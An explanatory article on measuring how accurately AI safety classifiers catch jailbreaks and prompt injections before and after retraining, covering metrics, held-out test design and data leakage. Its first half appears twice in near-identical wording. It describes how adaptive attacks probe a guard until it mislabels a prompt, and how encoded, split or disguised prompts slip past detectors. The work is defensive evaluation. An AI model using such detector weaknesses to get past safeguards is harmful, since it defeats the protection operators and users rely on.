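# Measuring a Safety Classifier's Accuracy Before and After Retraining on Adversarial Samples

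## What is measured when a detector is retrained on attacks

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that reads the messages passing between users and a large language model and labels each one as an attack or as benign. It is separate from the model it protects and usually much smaller. Companies use detectors to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Attackers keep finding prompts that the detector misses, so the operator repeatedly collects those prompts, retrains the detector on them and deploys the new version.

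It is hard to tell whether retraining helped, because both the detector and the attacks have changed by the time anyone measures. The answer can matter a good deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

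### The detector and the model behind it

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function that maps each possible prompt to 0 (benign) or 1 (malicious). The function has trainable parameters, but the language model behind it stays fixed.

Real deployments are more complicated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements tried at Anthropic. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. An exchange classifier checks the reply together with the prompt, so it can catch a harmful reply that looks harmless out of context. Another arrangement saves money by chaining two classifiers. A cheap one screens everything, and a more accurate one examines only what the first flagged, which was about a tenth of traffic in one version.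 Flagged queries are not always refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the safeguards sent them to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

An attack that the first stage of the chain passes never reaches the second, so retraining the second stage will not recover it. Anyone who reports a figure for "the detector" should say whether it covers one classifier or the whole chain.

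Developers retrain the detector more often than the model because it is much faster and cheaper to change. Piet and colleagues note that a frontier model's safety training often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production detector with 1.7 billion parameters, built at the security company Sangfor. Adapting it to a new threat takes 16 hours, or 24 when the first training pass falls short, and about two of those hours are human work. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Keeping the detector separate from the model also lets a company ship the same model with different detectors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

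### One round

A round starts with the detector now in service. Someone collects attacks against it, which may come from a red team (people whose job is to attack the system), a program that generates variants, or live traffic. The detector labels each attack, and the ones it labels benign are the missed attacks. The operator most wants these for training because they show where the detector fails. The operator adds them to the accumulated samples, which are the attacks kept from every round so far, then retrains the detector on all of these samples together with benign prompts and deploys the new version. The next round starts with that version.

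Systems vary in how much their training data differs from the original attacks, and this affects what one can later measure. At Sangfor, a confirmed threat comes with at least 30 examples, from which language models write roughly 4,000 new prompts, half of them benign. The system keeps 50–70% of these. In the two cases Ming and colleagues tested, a detector trained only on prompts that the old detector misclassified or classified with low confidence caught fewer attacks and wrongly flagged more benign prompts than one trained on a mix of hard and easy examples.

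Designs also differ in where training starts. Ming and colleagues train a fresh model from the same base each time, on everything retained so far, so that they can discard a bad round without it affecting later versions. Other designs continue training the previous detector, so an early mistake can persist.

D0 is the first detector, At is the set of attacks collected in round t, and Dt is the detector after round t. The attacks in At target D(t-1), the version in service when the round began, and Dt has trained on material from A1 through At. For example, A2 contains the attacks against D1, the first retrained detector.

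### Counting right and wrong answers

Most detectors score how likely a prompt is to be an attack, say from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign prompts. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Because moving the threshold changes how many attacks are caught without any retraining, a fair comparison of two versions normally holds the share of benign prompts flagged fixed.

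Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 1,000 attack prompts and 1,000 benign ones (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign prompts | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks flagged, 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all prompts labelled correctly, (900 + 980) / 2,000, or 94%.

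Accuracy is the most quoted of these numbers, but it is the hardest to apply to other traffic because it depends on the mix of attacks and benign prompts. If 100 prompts out of 10,000 are attacks, the same detector labels 90 attacks and 9,702 benign prompts correctly, and its accuracy rises to 97.9% even though the detector hasn't changed. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, uses accuracy as its main measure but also reports the two error rates, which readers can apply to a different mix.

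Recall alone misleads just as easily. Before retraining, Sangfor's detector caught 97.38% of a set of role-play attacks, but it also flagged 66.87% of the benign prompts in the same test. After retraining, recall was 97.70% and the false-positive rate was 1.71%. Nearly all the improvement was on benign prompts, which recall does not measure.

Operators also publish flag rates on live traffic, where nobody knows the true labels. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes both correct and incorrect flags. If nearly all traffic is benign, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but recall cannot be estimated from the flag rate.

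Attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved within a stated number of attempts. A goal might be a detailed answer to one forbidden question, and an attacker may try many prompts to get it. With a miss rate of 10% and ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one prompt gets past the detector is 1 − 0.9^10, about 65%. (Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.) Even when a prompt gets past the detector, the model may still refuse to answer. Piet and colleagues found that 43% of the attacks their retrained detector missed produced no harmful reply. The success rate can therefore change while recall stays the same, for example because the attackers had more attempts or the operator replaced the model behind the detector.

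### Accuracy before retraining and accuracy after

Every round offers two natural moments to take a measurement. Accuracy before retraining is the accuracy of D(t-1) on At: the detector meets new attacks that it has not trained on. Accuracy after retraining is the accuracy of Dt on some stated test set. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, call the first "iteration accuracy" and the second "temporal accuracy", names that are easy to mix up. (A set that contains only attacks yields a recall. To get an accuracy, the evaluator has to add benign prompts, and then the mix matters as above.)

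Accuracy before retraining measures how well the deployed detector handles prompts it has not seen. Accuracy after retraining, tracked across versions on the same test set, shows whether the detector has improved over time.

The detection rate on each new round of attacks can stay flat while the rate on a fixed test set rises. Suppose D0 catches 60% of A1, D1 catches 60% of A2 and D2 catches 60% of A3. Retraining may still have helped, because A2 was a fresh set of attacks against a detector that had already learned from A1, and D0 might have caught only 30% of it. Meanwhile, D0, D1 and D2 might catch 80%, 88% and 91% of a fixed test set. That would show real improvement on the kind of attacks in that set, but not how well the detector will do against next month's attacks.

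The Sangfor results include scores on both familiar and new attacks. They use the F1 score, a number out of 100 that falls when a detector misses attacks or flags benign prompts. The fifth retrained version scored 98.44 on role-play attacks, which it had just been trained for, but 68.67 on the next threat to arrive, requests disguised in mathematical symbols. Its successor, trained for that threat, scored 97.00 on it.

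The evaluator has to take the first measurement on everything collected, before any filtering, and report that they did. If the operator keeps only the attacks that D(t-1) missed and then tests D(t-1) on them, its recall is zero by construction.

The second measurement is ambiguous when a paper doesn't name the test set, and this problem is harder to notice. "94% after three rounds" might be D3's score on the attacks it was trained on, on held-out prompts from the same generated set, on prompts set aside before the project began, or on new attacks written against D3. I expect these four figures to differ, often by a lot. Only the last two test sets come from outside the loop that produced the training data up to D3.

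## What is measured when a detector is retrained on attacks

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that labels each message between users and a large language model as an attack or as benign. It is separate from the model it protects and usually much smaller. Companies use detectors against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Attackers keep finding prompts that a given detector misses, so the operator repeatedly collects those prompts, retrains the detector on them and deploys the new version.

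It is hard to tell whether retraining helped, because both the detector and the attacks have changed by the time anyone checks. The answer can matter a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

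### The detector and the model behind it

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function that maps every possible prompt to 0 (benign) or 1 (malicious). The function has trainable parameters, but the language model behind it stays fixed.

Real deployments are more complicated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements tried at Anthropic. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. An exchange classifier checks the reply together with the prompt, so it can catch a reply that looks harmless out of context. Another arrangement saves money by chaining two classifiers. A cheap one screens everything, and a more accurate one examines only what the first flags, about a tenth of traffic in one version. Flagged queries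 are not always refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed them to a less capable model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

When a detector runs a lightweight classifier before a more accurate one, an attack that the first lets through never reaches the second, so retraining the second won't help catch it. Anyone who reports a figure for "the detector" should say whether it covers one classifier or the whole chain.

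Operators retrain the detector more often than the model because it is much cheaper to change. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that its safety training often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more. By contrast, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter production detector at the security company Sangfor that takes 16 hours to adapt to a new threat, or 24 when the first training pass falls short. About two of those hours are human work. The previous manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Keeping the detector separate also lets a company ship one model behind different detectors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

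### One round

A round starts when someone collects attacks against the detector in service. The attacks may come from a red team (people whose job is to attack the system), a program that generates variants, or live traffic. The detector labels each one. Those it labels benign are the missed attacks, which the operator most wants for training because they show where the detector fails. They join the accumulated samples, the attacks collected in every round so far. The operator retrains the detector on the accumulated samples and benign prompts, then deploys the new version, and the next round starts from it.

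The training data may differ quite a bit from the original attacks. At Sangfor, a confirmed threat comes with at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write roughly 4,000 new prompts, half of them benign, and the system keeps 50–70% of the new prompts. In the two cases Ming and colleagues tested, a detector trained only on prompts that the old detector got wrong or classified with low confidence caught fewer attacks and wrongly flagged more benign prompts than one trained on a mix of hard and easy examples.

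Systems also differ in where training starts. Ming and colleagues train a new model from the same base each round, on all the data retained so far, so that they can discard a bad round without affecting later versions. AdaptiveGuard, a rival system they tested, keeps fine-tuning the detector already in service.

D0 is the first detector, At is the set of attacks collected in round t, and Dt is the detector after round t. The attacks in At target D(t-1), the version in service when the round began, and Dt has trained on material from A1 through At. For example, D1 is the first retrained detector, and A2 is the set of attacks collected against it.

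### Counting right and wrong answers

Most detectors give each prompt a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it. In two tests, for example, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that their classifier would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks without any retraining, but it also flags more benign prompts. A fair comparison of two versions therefore keeps the rate of wrong flags the same for both.

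Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 1,000 attack prompts and 1,000 benign ones (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign prompts | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks flagged, 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all prompts labelled correctly, (900 + 980) / 2,000, or 94%.

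Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to quote but the hardest to apply to other traffic, because it depends on the mix of attacks and benign prompts. If the same detector processes 10,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, it labels 90 attacks and 9,702 benign prompts correctly. Its accuracy rises to 97.9%, although the detector is unchanged. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99% on the same prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, uses accuracy as its main measure but also reports the two error rates, which readers can apply to a different mix.

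Recall alone can mislead just as easily. Sangfor's original detector caught 97.38% of a set of role-play attacks but also flagged 66.87% of the benign prompts in the same test. After retraining, recall was 97.70% and the false-positive rate was 1.71%. Almost all of the improvement was on benign prompts, which recall doesn't measure.

Operators also publish flag rates on live traffic, where nobody knows the true labels. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes both correct and incorrect flags, so if nearly all traffic is benign, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but recall can't be estimated from it.

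Attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved within a stated number of attempts. A goal might be a detailed answer to one forbidden question, and an attacker may try many prompts to get it. With a miss rate of 10% and ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one prompt gets past the detector is 1 − 0.9^10, about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only a guide to the size of the effect. The model may also refuse a prompt that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues found that 43% of the attacks their retrained detector missed produced no harmful reply. The success rate can therefore change while recall stays the same, for example because attackers had more attempts or the operator replaced the model behind the detector.

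### Accuracy before retraining and accuracy after

Accuracy before retraining is the accuracy of D(t-1) on At: the detector meets new attacks that it has not trained on. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, call this "iteration accuracy". Accuracy after retraining, their "temporal accuracy", is the accuracy of Dt on a stated test set. (A set that contains only attacks yields a recall. To get an accuracy, the evaluator has to add benign prompts, and then the mix matters as above.)

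Accuracy before retraining helps show whether the deployed detector can handle prompts it has not seen. Comparing the accuracy of successive retrained versions on the same test set helps show whether the detector has improved over time.

A detector's catch rate on each new round of attacks can stay flat while its catch rate on a fixed test set rises. Suppose D0 catches 60% of A1, D1 catches 60% of A2, and D2 catches 60% of A3. Retraining may still have helped, because A2 was a fresh set of attacks against D1, which had already learned from A1, and D0 might have caught only 30% of it. On a fixed test set, D0, D1, and D2 might catch 80%, 88%, and 91%. Those figures would show improvement on the kinds of attacks in that test set, but not how well the detector will handle next month's attacks.

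The Sangfor results show how much a retrained detector's score can depend on the attacks used to test it. They use the F1 score, which is out of 100 and falls when a detector misses attacks or flags benign prompts. The fifth retrained version scored 98.44 on role-play attacks, the threat it had just trained for. It scored 68.67 on the next threat to arrive, requests disguised in mathematical symbols. Its successor, trained for that threat, scored 97.00 on it.

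If the operator keeps only the attacks that D(t-1) missed and then tests D(t-1) on them, recall is zero by construction. The evaluator has to measure pre-retraining accuracy on everything collected, before any filtering, and state that this was done.

Accuracy after retraining can mislead in a less obvious way when a report doesn't name the test set. "94% after three rounds" might be D3's accuracy on the attacks it was trained on, on other prompts from the same generator, on prompts held out before the project began, or on new attacks written against D3. These four figures can differ, so readers can't interpret a curve of accuracy across rounds unless they know which test set was used at each point.

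The main distinction is between in-loop data and a held-out set. In-loop data are all prompts that the cycle of attack and retraining produced, and any prompts derived from them, including variants that never entered training. A held-out set is a group of prompts set aside before the first round and never used to generate attacks or to train, tune or choose a detector.

Fable 5 is a public example of why a detection rate should be reported with its test set. In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to a US government ban, and Anthropic took the model offline for about two weeks. Anthropic (2026) described an improved classifier, aimed at the reported behaviour, as part of the remedy. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure is recall on the one technique the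 classifier was built to stop, and it does not extend to other attack families (groups of attacks that share an underlying technique, whatever their wording). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

### Adaptive attacks and natural drift

An adaptive attack is built using feedback from the detector it is meant to evade. In *DARWIN* (2026), a system for training a guard model, an attack program has a fixed maximum number of tries at disguising each prompt and stops at the first version that the guard mislabels. Raising that maximum will usually lower recall even if the guard is unchanged, so a result against adaptive attacks needs to be reported with the maximum used.

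Natural drift is change over time in the prompts that users and attackers send, when no one is targeting the detector. Piet and colleagues study this case by tracking jailbreaks as they spread and lose popularity online. They assume an attacker who does not know about the detector or does not tailor prompts to it. Ordinary users' prompts also change, which can raise the false-positive rate even if recall stays the same. Keeping up with drift is useful, but it is little evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who can query it.

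An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular detector. Prompts in A1 that someone tuned against D0 are adaptive for D0 but not for its replacement, D1, so D1 may do well on them without being any harder to attack with new prompts. A single round of production data can contain both adaptive and non-adaptive prompts, because Sangfor's team gathers new techniques from customer feedback, internal red-team exercises, recent papers and security forums. An evaluator who records where each prompt came from can separate the two kinds later.

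Piet and colleagues also assume that a prompt's correct label never changes. That is reasonable for ten months of jailbreaks, but not when the operator changes the rules. Some of the gaps that Ming and colleagues set out to close involve newly regulated content, which might well be labeled benign in an older test set. Labels can also become outdated when an operator loosens a safeguard. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to curb false positives. A reduction that large could come from a detector that distinguishes harmless from dangerous biology more reliably, from a higher threshold, or from a decision to permit more. If the permitted uses have changed, the evaluator has to relabel the test prompts and rerun the old detector on them before comparing it with the new one.

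## Setting aside test prompts before the first round

A prompt can be missing from the training data and still be a close copy of something in it. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained the same small classifier on synthetic prompts under two splits. When a random tenth of the training pool served as the test set, the classifier labelled every test prompt correctly. When most of the test attacks belonged to three types absent from training, accuracy was 75.5%, while flagging every prompt in that test set would have scored 66.0%. Overlap probably explains much of the perfect score, since 70.1% of the test prompts in the random split shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

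The evaluator therefore has to decide before the first round how different the test prompts should be from the training data, because a prompt is no longer unseen once the attackers or the training team have worked with it.

### Grades of unseen prompts

The table runs roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What is new in the test prompt | What training already contains | What high recall supports |
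|---|---|---|
| The wording of a known seed prompt | Other wordings of the same seed | The detector tolerates small changes to attacks it has seen |
| The harmful request inside a known attack | The same attack applied to other requests | The detector recognises that attack whatever the request |
| The version of a known technique | Other versions of the technique | The detector can cope with modest changes by attackers who reuse the technique |
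| The attack family | Only other families | The detector can catch some techniques that nobody has collected yet |
| The data source | Prompts from other authors, sites or generators | The score does not depend on the habits of one collection |

A high score on reworded seeds is little more than a check that training ran properly. A low score is more useful, because a detector that misses rewordings of its training prompts has probably memorised the originals.

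A test set of reworded seeds can look broader than it is. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, evaluated four detectors on twelve jailbreak families and found that one published attack set repeated a single request, changing little except the text appended to it. High recall on that set might mean only that a detector recognises the request. They rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests to test whether a detector recognises the attack across many kinds of request.

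Attack families cause a different problem, because the evaluator decides where one family ends and the next begins. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one jailbreak type at a time and reported near-perfect results on three of them. All three belonged to the same broader group, so the training data still included the other two when one was held out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn and reported 99.98% mean recall with no false positives. All four try to extract an application's hidden instructions, and they may well be similar enough to make the held-out family easy to detect.

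An evaluator can keep close variants of the test attacks out of training by giving each attack two labels, a specific technique and a broad group, and holding out the whole group. The report should name the attack left in training that is most similar to those held out. DARWIN also kept some attack families out of training.

### Splitting first and generating variants afterwards

The evaluator starts by removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set, with one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% were near-copies of another request. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of maths problems. Splitting such a set at random will almost always put near-copies in both the test set and the retraining set.

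How much duplicates inflate measured accuracy depends on how many of them appear in both the training and test sets. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measured this effect in a related field, on classifiers that sort images of malicious programs. After deduplication, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and did not measurably fall on the two with little or none.

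*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a rule that evaluators could copy. The researchers dropped a test prompt if more than half of its tokens (words or pieces of words) fell in eight-token sequences that it shared with a single training message. They checked prompts too short for this rule for exact matches. If any prompt built from a jailbreak template failed, they removed the whole template, which eliminated 18 of 114 templates. These removals reduced the set from 6,532 prompts to 6,290. The rule wrongly matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones, but the researchers kept it because they had set it before collecting any data.

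Word overlap misses paraphrases, so the evaluator also needs a similarity measure based on meaning. There is no standard threshold for this measure, but reading pairs just above and just below a candidate value is a sensible way to choose one. The evaluator should fix the threshold before any detector has produced a score. The comparison should cover the data D0 was trained on before the project began, as well as the new prompts.

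Next, the evaluator groups the remaining prompts, recording the seed, attack template, family and source of each. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) did this on a large scale in *SoK*. They merged twenty public prompt-injection datasets, removed exact duplicates and, where the text allowed, separated the reusable template from the instruction it carried. The merged dataset contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They also tried to identify attack types automatically by clustering the templates with a text encoder instructed to focus on a prompt's structure rather than its request. The clusters' agreement with their own taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so clustering can suggest groups, but a person should still check them.

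Recording whether each attack ever worked is also useful, because only about 2% of the distinct submissions from two public competitions in that corpus achieved their objective. A detector that misses many failed attempts may therefore be less dangerous than its recall suggests, and catching them all might not make it safer.

The evaluator then assigns whole groups to training or testing, so that no group contributes to both. A third portion serves for choosing the threshold, the training settings and the next version of the detector, so that the held-out set plays no part in those choices. (Splitting by date is a separate design, suited to measuring natural drift.)

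The evaluator freezes the held-out set and records its hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash. The evaluator should store the hash and the date where the training team cannot edit them, so that a reader can confirm that the file used to score D5 is the one that existed before A1. The file should contain the labels and groups as well as the prompts, since someone could otherwise change a result by relabelling a few hard cases. If a label is wrong, the evaluator can issue a corrected file with a new hash and rerun the earlier detectors on it.

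No one generates variants until this is done. Training variants come from the training seeds and test variants from the held-out seeds. The evaluator adds the test variants to the frozen set and hashes it again before the first attack. Writing the test variants with human writers, or with a different language model from the one used for training variants, helps because the classifier may otherwise do well on the test by having learned one generator's style.

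### A worked example with 80 seeds

Suppose a team has 80 attack prompts as seeds, and a program has written 20 variants of each, making 1,600 prompts. The team shuffles them and sets aside 20%, or 320, for testing.

Each test prompt shares its seed with 19 other prompts, and on average about 15 of those are in the training set. The chance that none of them are is about 3 in 100 trillion, so for practical purposes every test prompt has a seed already represented in training. The team would therefore be measuring recall on new wordings of those seeds.

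If the team instead splits by seed, it keeps 16 seeds (320 prompts) for testing and 64 seeds (1,280 prompts) for training. The sets are the same sizes as before, but no test prompt shares a seed with a training prompt. The team can also see how little independent evidence it has. If the detector misses every variant of one seed, recall drops by 6.25 points, so the 320 prompts may carry little more information than 16 would.

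A split by seed can still leave a lot in common. Suppose the program made its variants by applying the same 20 alterations to every seed. Each alteration would then appear on both sides, and the detector could score well by recognising the alterations. Putting every pair of prompts that share a seed or an alteration into one group would not help, because all 1,600 would end up in the same group. The team can split both ways instead, holding out 16 seeds and 4 alterations:

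| | 16 alterations used in training | 4 held-out alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 training seeds | 1,024 prompts for training | 256 test prompts: known seed, new alteration |
| 16 held-out seeds | 256 test prompts: new seed, known alteration | 64 test prompts: both new |

This leaves the team with a fifth fewer training prompts but gives it three test sets that it can score separately. If recall is 95% on new seeds with known alterations but 50% on known seeds with new alterations, the detector has learned to depend on the known alterations. A single recall figure pooled across the three sets would not show this dependence.

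Attack families need the same treatment. If the 80 seeds came from eight families of ten seeds each, a random split by seed would almost certainly put seeds from most or all families in both the training and test sets. To test on new families, the team might hold out two whole families, which gives 400 test prompts.

### Benign prompts altered in the same ways

The benign half of the held-out set needs as much care as the attacks. If every encoded or oddly formatted prompt in the test is an attack, a classifier can get a perfect score by flagging anything that looks strange.

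Akhi shows how far this can distort a result. The three attack types missing from training were encoded prompts, prompts split into parts, and a handful of prompts in other languages. Without any examples of the first two, accuracy on a test built around them was 66.7%. Adding 24 examples to the training data raised it to 96.5%, and adding 48 or 120 did no better. Accuracy also rose, from 80.6% to 97.6%, on attacks built from components that the 24 examples did not contain. By contrast, training on a quarter, a half or all of the original data made no consistent difference on the full test.

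The main test set contained no harmless prompts in encoded or split form, so Akhi wrote 200 more prompts using structures found nowhere in the dataset, half of them malicious and half harmless. On the encoded prompts, recall rose from 23.3% to 96.0% after retraining on the 24 examples, but the share of harmless prompts that the detector correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. With 50 malicious and 50 harmless encoded prompts, accuracy fell from about 58% to 53%. A test containing only attacks would have shown a 73-point gain, even though the detector had mostly learned to flag encoded text.

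ProtectAI v2, a published detector in the same study, had a similar flaw that the main test could not reveal. It caught all 300 encoded attacks in that test, but let through only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts in the additional set.

The remedy is to apply each alteration to benign seeds as well, and to split those seeds by group in the same way. When a new jailbreak technique appears, Ming and colleagues' training-data system at Sangfor rewrites both harmful and benign seeds in the new form. It also requires 20–30% of the benign examples to be harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An evaluator can build test prompts in the same way from seeds withheld from the training system.

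*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) adds a useful precaution. Whenever the researchers held out an attack family, they also held out the benign sessions recorded on the same machines. Otherwise, a detector could have learned what ordinary activity on those machines looked like and flagged the held-out attacks because they looked different.

A held-out set needs some ordinary user prompts, scored separately from the rewritten ones, because rewritten prompts cannot be used to estimate the false-positive rate on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of benign instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the user prompts, depending on the language model it was used with.

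### Holding out a whole data source

Prompts from one collection tend to share formatting, length, topics and authors, and a detector can learn these along with the signs of an attack. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

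Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Two datasets shared a task and counted as one, so there were 17 repetitions. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

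| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Ordinary cross-validation also tests on prompts kept out of training, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts. The official test sets that some of the datasets provide have the same problem. On Llama-3.1-8B they gave an AUC of 0.997 because they share their dataset's characteristics. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the whole dataset was left out of training, although the two figures come from somewhat different samples.

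One likely reason is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts. A classifier can label the prompts in those datasets correctly just by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time from the same activations. This cannot explain the whole gap, because it was still 12.5 points of accuracy across five datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts in a related classifier, and that classifier's AUC barely changed.

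A retraining loop can easily draw all its training attacks from one generator and all its benign prompts from live traffic. The detector may then learn to tell the generator's prompts from users' prompts. If it does, its recall on held-out prompts from the generator will look excellent, even if it misses attacks from other sources.

A new attack family can be a harder test than a new source. When Fomin left out one dataset, others of the same kind usually stayed in training. Leaving out a whole category of attack lowered AUC by a further 2.8 points. This mainly affected plain harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, while jailbreaks and indirect injections changed by about a point or less. The strongest held-out set therefore contains attack families that are absent from training, collected by people who supplied none of the training data.

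The average also hides large differences between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector caught 90.8% of one left-out set of plain harmful requests and 42.8% of another. An operator who held out only the first set would have judged the detector much more favorably than one who held out only the second, so it is better to hold out two or three sources and report the result for each. Fomin points out that these results don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker, because the left-out datasets were fixed in advance.

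### Public prompts and newly written ones

Another weakness of public test sets is that the detector's developers may have trained on them, which an evaluator who starts from someone else's model often cannot check. Writing new prompts avoids this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points, but it scored just 56.2% on the public prompts.

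These scores are accuracies, so they depend on the mix of attacks and benign prompts. The public set had about 500 benign prompts out of 1,300, and the new set had 10 out of 145. Over the whole test, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of benign ones. If those rates held on both sets, its accuracy would be about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. The actual scores were 51.1% and 24.8%, so nearly all of the model's apparent failure to generalise comes from the shortage of benign prompts in the new set. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B predicts a drop of about 3 points, so its 57-point drop needs another explanation.

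Qwen3Guard-8B may have done worse on the new prompts because it had been trained on the public ones, but the study could not prove this. The new prompts were also harder. The study's author wrote them, many in the style of a business or research enquiry, and some read like questions an innocent person might ask. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Qwen3Guard-8B plainly did badly on this style of attack, but the experiment cannot show whether it did so because the prompts were new or because they were well disguised.

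Someone building a held-out set can measure accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompt styles separately by commissioning new prompts in both, with the same share of benign prompts in each group.

### Rapid Response and later results

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effect of retraining on a handful of attacks, and it split its data more carefully than many later evaluations. It used six jailbreak strategies and three sets of attacks: one for training, one to test the same strategies, and one to test an unseen variant of each. Each set drew on 100 AdvBench requests, and no request appeared in more than one set.

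In one study, researchers took one successful example of each attack strategy, had a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and fine-tuned an existing guard model on these attacks. Averaged over three target models, attack success fell by 99.6% on the strategies already seen and by 93.6% on unseen variants. The researchers reset the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, so a stricter threshold does not explain the improvement.

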